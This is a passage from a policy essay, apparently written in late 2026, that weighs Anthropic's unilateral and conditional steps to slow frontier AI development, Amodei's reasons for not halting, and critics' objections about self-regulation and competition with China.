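Amodei later cited the Accord as advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The Accord brings more companies into a common arrangement than one company's promise could. But audits alone don't slow AI development, and the companies didn't agree to a slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord might make a later slowdown easier to verify if the auditors have enough access and independence.

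EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic promised, in a new roadmap, to produce a policy framework on the speed of development by January 15, 2027. The company thought that rules against releasing dangerous models might need an addition to address the pace of research.

### What Anthropic does alone

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic went public, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. Amodei also announced some steps Anthropic would take without waiting for such a law.

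Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

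| Step | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic alone | Begun |
| Pause in general release of new advanced models | Anthropic alone | In effect |
| Delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Anthropic alone | Under way |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve the next | Anthropic alone | Adopted |
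| Evaluators inside every frontier developer | The other companies, or a government that requires it | The Accord advocates similar steps |
| 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps to improve the next | Congress | Proposed |
| Common limits on the pace of progress in democracies | Other developers and their governments | Proposed |
| Coordination with China | Both governments | An incident hotline and talks, but no limit on development |

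The unilateral steps went further than many people would have predicted from a company that had just given up its strictest promise. They show that a company in close competition can hold back on its own for a few weeks, so Kaplan's remark about competitors blazing ahead doesn't fully describe what Anthropic can do.

Still, these delays are short, and the longer ones all depend on what others do. The clearest example is the waiting period, which a law would make four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. We would expect this from conditional restraint, since a company loses ground by waiting only if its competitors don't wait too. Anthropic could make the offer explicit by naming the competitors whose agreement would lead it to wait 60 days without a law.

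### Why Amodei won't stop

In the November essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on the inevitability claim.

The danger that China will build advanced AI first is a reason to keep building only if China would not join a well-verified halt, and the evidence on whether it would is mixed. This danger can't justify refusing a joint halt, because nobody would build advanced AI first under one. At most, it is a reason to insist on strict verification.

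The benefits would be a reason to build even if Anthropic had no rivals. They are a weaker reason if China will build anyway, because China would probably discover the same medicines. Anthropic might still discover them sooner, which matters to people who are ill now. Amodei wrote in September that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A supporter of a halt has to accept that some people would die waiting, and can only answer that many more might die if people lost control of the technology.

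The belief that people can build AI safely also has nothing to do with rivals. It bears on the safety objection, so Amodei should defend it with evidence about Anthropic's systems. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test a model, and on whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than on chance. That is true, but care can reduce a risk without reducing it enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

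So Amodei has reasons to build besides the fact that others will. If China and every American competitor agreed to stop, he would still have two reasons to go on, perhaps more slowly. He could therefore refuse a joint halt without contradicting himself, as long as he didn't blame the refusal on China.

He does promise that "we would stop" in one case, if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and he attaches no condition about competitors. This seems to conflict with the Responsible Scaling Policy, where Anthropic argues that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the world less safe. The two are consistent if safe AI is impossible for everybody, because then having a careful developer build it would be no better than leaving it to a careless one.

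But the promise may be hard to trigger. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet doesn't trigger it, because something can be possible before anyone knows how to do it. An engineer who believes that a safe design exists can keep believing that after any number of failures. The promise would mean more if Anthropic described the findings that would change its mind, set a date by which it expected to have a plan, and let someone outside the company decide whether it had one.

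### Anthropic's founding rationale

Amodei's account of why Anthropic exists goes beyond the claim that someone else would build AI anyway. He writes that the company could make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

Amodei also explains how Anthropic's building AI would change what others do, a step that Altman's 2015 email left out. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt and attracts good staff by behaving responsibly, which pushes other companies to do the same. When a candidate accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe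 AI.

It is plausible that other companies copy Anthropic's good practices, and the spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is some evidence that they do. But Amodei accepts that setting an example works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Whether Anthropic has lowered the total risk depends on which effect is larger, and his evidence of copying does not show how much faster other companies built to keep up with it.

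Mowshowitz accepts that rivals copy Anthropic, but thinks they copy its speed as well as its safety practices. He argues that this isn't a good trade if the best practices are still far from good enough. He adds that Amodei concedes a company can influence others from second place, so someone who takes the rationale seriously could ask why Anthropic needs to be at the front. Amodei answers that Anthropic would have less influence in second place, but it would also do less to hurry everyone else.

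### Who should set the pace?

Karpf, writing after the September essay, thinks Amodei probably means what he writes, but objects that AI companies shouldn't be the ones to set the pace. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic would revise them if they hindered it. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market launch.

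Karpf's best argument is that the embedded evaluators can't force Anthropic to do anything. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks let supervisors in because the government makes them, while Anthropic invites its evaluators. He thinks the evaluators would also be tempted to join the company, where entry-level jobs pay around $400,000 a year. He expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

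Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei believes we should trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei was already calling on governments in September to make other companies accept evaluators, and in November he proposed a law. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further than Congress in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the law. A wait of 60 to 90 days would hold Anthropic to a much stricter standard than its present practice.

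Karpf is right that Anthropic has an interest in which rules Congress chooses. One critic thought the draft bill that leaked in October might make it harder to block a dangerous release, which is a reason to read Anthropic's proposals closely. Such a release would also endanger people who have no say in what AI companies decide. That is a reason for a public body to set the limits, even if every company were trustworthy.

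### The fear of losing the lead

Others object that Amodei would slow down the wrong companies. Suppose American developers take an extra eighteen months, which is within the year or two he hopes for. If Chinese developers are eight months behind and don't slow down, they will finish ten months ahead. The American companies will have had more time for safety research, but they won't be able to ensure that anyone uses it. This is a serious objection to a long slowdown by democracies alone, and Amodei partly accepts it, since he treats an authoritarian victory as a reason not to stop.

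According to Mowshowitz's summary of the reply, there are other ways to hold China back, the fear of China has to be weighed against the need for safety, and the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and the equipment for making them. If tighter controls extended the American lead from eight months to two years, American developers could use the extra time for precautions.

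The controls might also make Chinese cooperation less likely, because Chinese officials regard them as hostile. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking an agreement, and they might give the United States something to bargain with. But if they don't slow China enough, and China won't agree to a limit, democracies can't take all the time he wants without losing their lead. A six-week delay doesn't raise this problem, because almost every estimate of the lead is longer than that.

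### Signs that an offer is meant

A sincere offer to slow down should be precise enough for someone to accept. A company can say which rivals would have to stop, what they would have to stop doing, who would check, and how long it would wait for an answer. "We would slow down if others did" specifies none of this, so a company can always decide that the condition hasn't been met.

The company should also be willing to accept outside inspection before its rivals do. This is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping, and no joint halt can work without inspection. Anthropic has made a start, but the arrangement would be more convincing if the evaluators were paid by someone else, could publish their findings without permission, and kept their access even if the company changed its mind. Other developers that welcomed Amodei's proposal could open themselves to inspection without waiting for him.

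A company's private actions are better evidence of what it wants than its essays. If its lobbyists support strict limits only until a bill has a chance of passing, it probably doesn't want the limits. A company that fears its rivals' recklessness should back rules that bind everyone, including rules that would make it lose its lead.

Restraint is also more convincing when it requires a sacrifice. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its waiting period, so investors evidently didn't think the company was giving up much. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and a safety measure isn't worse because shareholders like it. A better test will come if a competitor releases a stronger model while Anthropic is still withholding its own.
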